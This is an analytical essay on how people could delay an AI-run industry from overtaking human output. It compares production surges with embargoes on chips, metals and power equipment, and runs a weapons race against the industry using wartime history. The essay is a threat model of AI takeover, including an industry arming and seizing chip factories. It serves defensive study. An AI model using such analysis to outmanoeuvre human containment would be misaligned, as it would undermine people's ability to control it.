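By definition, a production surge levels off. People would gain much more time if they could keep their economy growing, perhaps with robot factories of their own. A human economy that doubled every 2.4 years would delay an industry starting at 3% by an extra six years, the same delay as permanently halving the industry's growth rate.

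### What denial buys

Suppose people withhold an input for good and this stretches the industry's doubling time from T to T′. Every doubling it still needs takes longer:

delay = N × (T′ − T)

Unlike a surge, lasting denial buys more time the further behind the industry is. It beats a surge if T′/T is greater than 1 + log₂k/N, which gives these thresholds:

| Size of the surge | T′/T needed if the industry starts at 3% | T′/T needed if it starts at half |
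|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Fourfold | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Tenfold | 1.7 | 4.3 |

When the industry is small, denial has to lengthen its doubling time by only 40% to buy more time than a fourfold surge in human production. Denial has to triple the doubling time once the industry is half the size of the human economy.

Most denial would be temporary, because the industry would eventually make the input or learn to do without it. If that takes D years, and meanwhile growth falls from r to r′, then

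delay = D × (1 − r′/r)

The fraction r′/r is the share of its normal growth that the industry keeps. If growth stops completely, the delay equals D, so denial buys more time than a fourfold surge after 2.4 years. If growth halves, denial has to last 4.8 years to do the same. To match a surge the size of the 1.6-fold rise in American GDP, denial has to last about ten months if growth stops and about 20 months if it halves.

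The formula holds only if the industry's output is still below human output when the denial ends. An industry that starts at half of human output and keeps half its growth rate overtakes people after 2.4 years instead of 1.2. The delay is 1.2 years, even if the industry needs another decade to replace the input.

D also has to exclude any time covered by stockpiles.

Surges are less useful when the industry grows faster. If it doubled every six months, a tenfold surge would buy 1.7 years instead of 4, while a three-year halt would still buy three years. At a doubling time of 2.2 years, which Binder uses to illustrate an economy that consumes part of its output, the tenfold surge would buy 7.3 years. But a faster-growing industry might also replace the input sooner, which would reduce the benefit of denial.

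### Estimates for chips, metals and power equipment

The next table applies the formula for temporary denial to each group of inputs. The replacement times come from the evidence on chip factories, magnets and turbines. The growth figures for chips and metals are judgements, since nobody has embargoed an industry like this. For power, there is a rough guide in Binder's calculations, in which the economy grew 42–77% as fast on solar power as on today's mix of fuels.

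| Input and case | Years to replace (D) | Share of growth kept (r′/r) | Delay if the industry starts at 3% | Delay if it starts at half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, low | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 years | 0.1 years |
| Chips, middle | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Chips, high | 10 | 0.1 | 9.0 years | 9.0 years |
| Metals, low | 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 years | 0.1 years |
| Metals, middle | 3 | 0.75 | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |
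| Metals, high | 8 | 0.5 | 4.0 years | 1.2 years |
| Power equipment, low | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 years | 0.2 years |
| Power equipment, middle | 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 years | 0.8 years |
| Power equipment, high | 6 | 0.4 | 3.6 years | 1.8 years |

For chips, the figure of three to five years is the time needed to build a new leading-edge factory if the industry already has the machines, and the figure of ten years is roughly how long China may need to make its first EUV chips. For metals, the low and middle cases assume that the industry has a rare earth mine and only has to learn to refine the ore and make magnets, while the high case includes opening a mine. For power equipment, the low and middle cases assume that the industry converts engine factories, while the high case assumes that it will accept only modern gas turbines.

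In the middle cases, withholding chips from a small industry buys about as much time as a fourfold surge in human production. Withholding metals or power equipment buys less than a year, about as much as a surge the size of the wartime rise in American GDP. In the high cases, withholding metals or power equipment would buy more time than a fourfold surge, but only if the industry was both slow to find a replacement and badly hurt without one. That seems unlikely for power, because an industry that badly hurt would settle for a cruder engine.

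The range for chips is wide partly because nobody knows how many the industry would hold when an embargo began. An industry that needed AI to do the thinking of 30 million workers would run short of chips within two months if it held a tenth of the world's AI chips, but only after about four years if it held them all. If it then stopped growing until it replaced its chip supply five years into the embargo, people would gain about 4.8 years in the first case and one year in the second. They would gain no time if software improved fast enough to prevent a shortage.

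The replacement time is just as uncertain. If replacement took decades, as Lee thought possible in the debate with Cotra, and the industry couldn't grow in the meantime, denial would buy far more time than any surge. But Cotra, quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, predicted that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably invent technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. If those inventions included a quick new way to make chips, denial could buy two years at most, less than a fourfold surge would.

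Epoch AI thinks it is quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated all AI research. But replacing human suppliers in as little as two years would require fast construction as well as fast invention.

The delays from withholding several inputs wouldn't simply add up. If a lack of chips stopped growth for five years, the industry could spend the first three learning to make magnets, and the magnet embargo would cause no further delay. It would cause further delay if the industry needed magnets to build its chip factories, or if the same few robots had to work on both chips and magnets.

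### Doing both

People could both temporarily withhold inputs and surge their own production. The time gained from each adds together, so a two-year halt and a fourfold surge would gain 4.4 years in total.

Lasting denial makes a surge more valuable, because each extra doubling then takes the industry longer. Suppose the industry starts at 3% of human output and denial stretches its doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.4. Denial alone adds six years to the time the industry needs to match human output, and a fourfold surge alone adds 2.4, but together they add 10.8.

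Denial can also give people time to complete a slow surge in production. The industry that starts at half of human output overtakes people before their four-year surge is complete. The surge alone delays that by 1.8 years, and a two-year halt alone delays it by two. If the halt begins on the same day as the surge, people have time to finish the surge, and the delay is 4.4 years.

People can use the goods they withhold to increase their own production. If the AI-run industry had been buying a quarter of the world's new chips, an embargo would leave everyone else with a third more. That would help only if people were short of chips, and an industry that was still small might not be buying enough to make much difference.

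A surge in human production would more likely need the same scarce inputs as the AI-run industry. The War Production Board concluded that "the history of war production is the history of the breaking of bottlenecks". By its account, the United States in the early 1940s was first short of factories and machine tools. Once the tools were installed, they used metal faster than the country could produce it. When there was enough metal, factories ran short of components such as bearings, valves, small motors and crankshafts.

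A surge that needed more chips would be slower than one that needed more shells. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* puts the lead time for EUV machines at 12 to 18 months. Even if ASML raised its output by 30% every year, it would take more than five years to quadruple it. People could build weapons sooner by taking chips from phones, cars and data centres, much as the Japanese took steel from trucks to build aircraft. This would be harder in a surge based on AI-directed labour, which would need the data centres.

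A surge can also depend on imports that look minor in the national accounts. At the start of the Second World War, the United States listed 136 raw materials as strategic or critical, and it had almost no domestic supply of 48 of them. It imported tantalum ore for vacuum tubes, balsa wood for bombers, and chromium, manganese and nickel for steel. All its imports in 1944, including food, were worth less than 5% of its war spending, but the War Production Board thought production would have suffered seriously without them.

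Italy and Japan couldn't import what they needed. Harrison blames this for the failure of their mobilisation. Italy never spent more than 23% of its national income on the war. Japan reached 76%, but only in 1944, shortly before its economy collapsed.

People trying to increase production could face the same problem. *Counting Atoms*, a self-published analysis, estimates that China makes half the world's transformers, so a surge without China would probably lack enough of them. If people had also come to depend on the AI-run industry's products, they would have to replace those products as well as add capacity, and k might fall below 1 before it rose.

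### Output and fighting power

An industry could become dangerous long before its output matched that of the human economy. People spend about 2.5% of the world's output on their armed forces. An industry with 3% of human output would spend more than that if it put nine-tenths of its output into weapons.

If people responded by raising military spending to 45% of output, slightly more than the American share in 1944, they would spend 18 times as much as before. To match them while still devoting nine-tenths of its output to weapons, the industry would have to become about 16 times as large, which would take four doublings, or 4.8 years at its full growth rate. People could therefore gain years in a race to make weapons mainly by converting existing factories, without a fourfold rise in total output.

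But the industry couldn't grow at its full rate while it spent nine-tenths of its output on weapons. If it put half of its reinvestable output into weapons, its growth would halve, as it might under an embargo. A human surge could therefore slow the industry by forcing it to arm. If the industry started at 3% of human output, permanently halving its growth would delay its catching up in total output by six years. The industry might ignore the threat and keep growing, but it would then have few weapons if people attacked.

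A smaller economy can outproduce a larger one in weapons by concentrating on them, as the Soviet Union did in 1942. Its GDP was about two-thirds of Germany's that year, according to Harrison, but it built nearly four times as many tanks and self-propelled guns and almost twice as many combat aircraft. It devoted 61% of its output to the war and received Allied aid. An AI-run industry has no population to feed and might devote an even larger share.

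The quality of the forces matters too. Harrison argues that German and Japanese forces fought so well that their enemies in the West and the Pacific had to build up a three-to-one advantage. If people needed the same advantage over the AI side, they would lose it about 1.9 years before the industry matched their weapons production, when it was still 1.6 doublings short. If human forces turned out to be better, the same calculation would work in reverse.

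People would also start with weapons they had made over decades. Suppose their stock equaled 20 years of current production and they kept producing at the same rate. Once the industry's yearly weapons output matched theirs, the industry would still need about four and a half years to build as large a stock, ignoring losses and weapons that became obsolete. Newer weapons might make the old stock less useful, but it could still matter a great deal in a war that began early.

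Neither response would do much in a war that lasted only weeks. Broadberry and Harrison argue that economic warfare weakens an enemy's fighting power later rather than immediately, because the weapons it already has still work. In a longer war, economic and military measures complement rather than replace each other, according to Harrison's *Economic Warfare* (2023). People would need enough weapons to keep the industry from seizing the factories that make chips or motors, and to survive until a shortage of those parts reduced what it could build.
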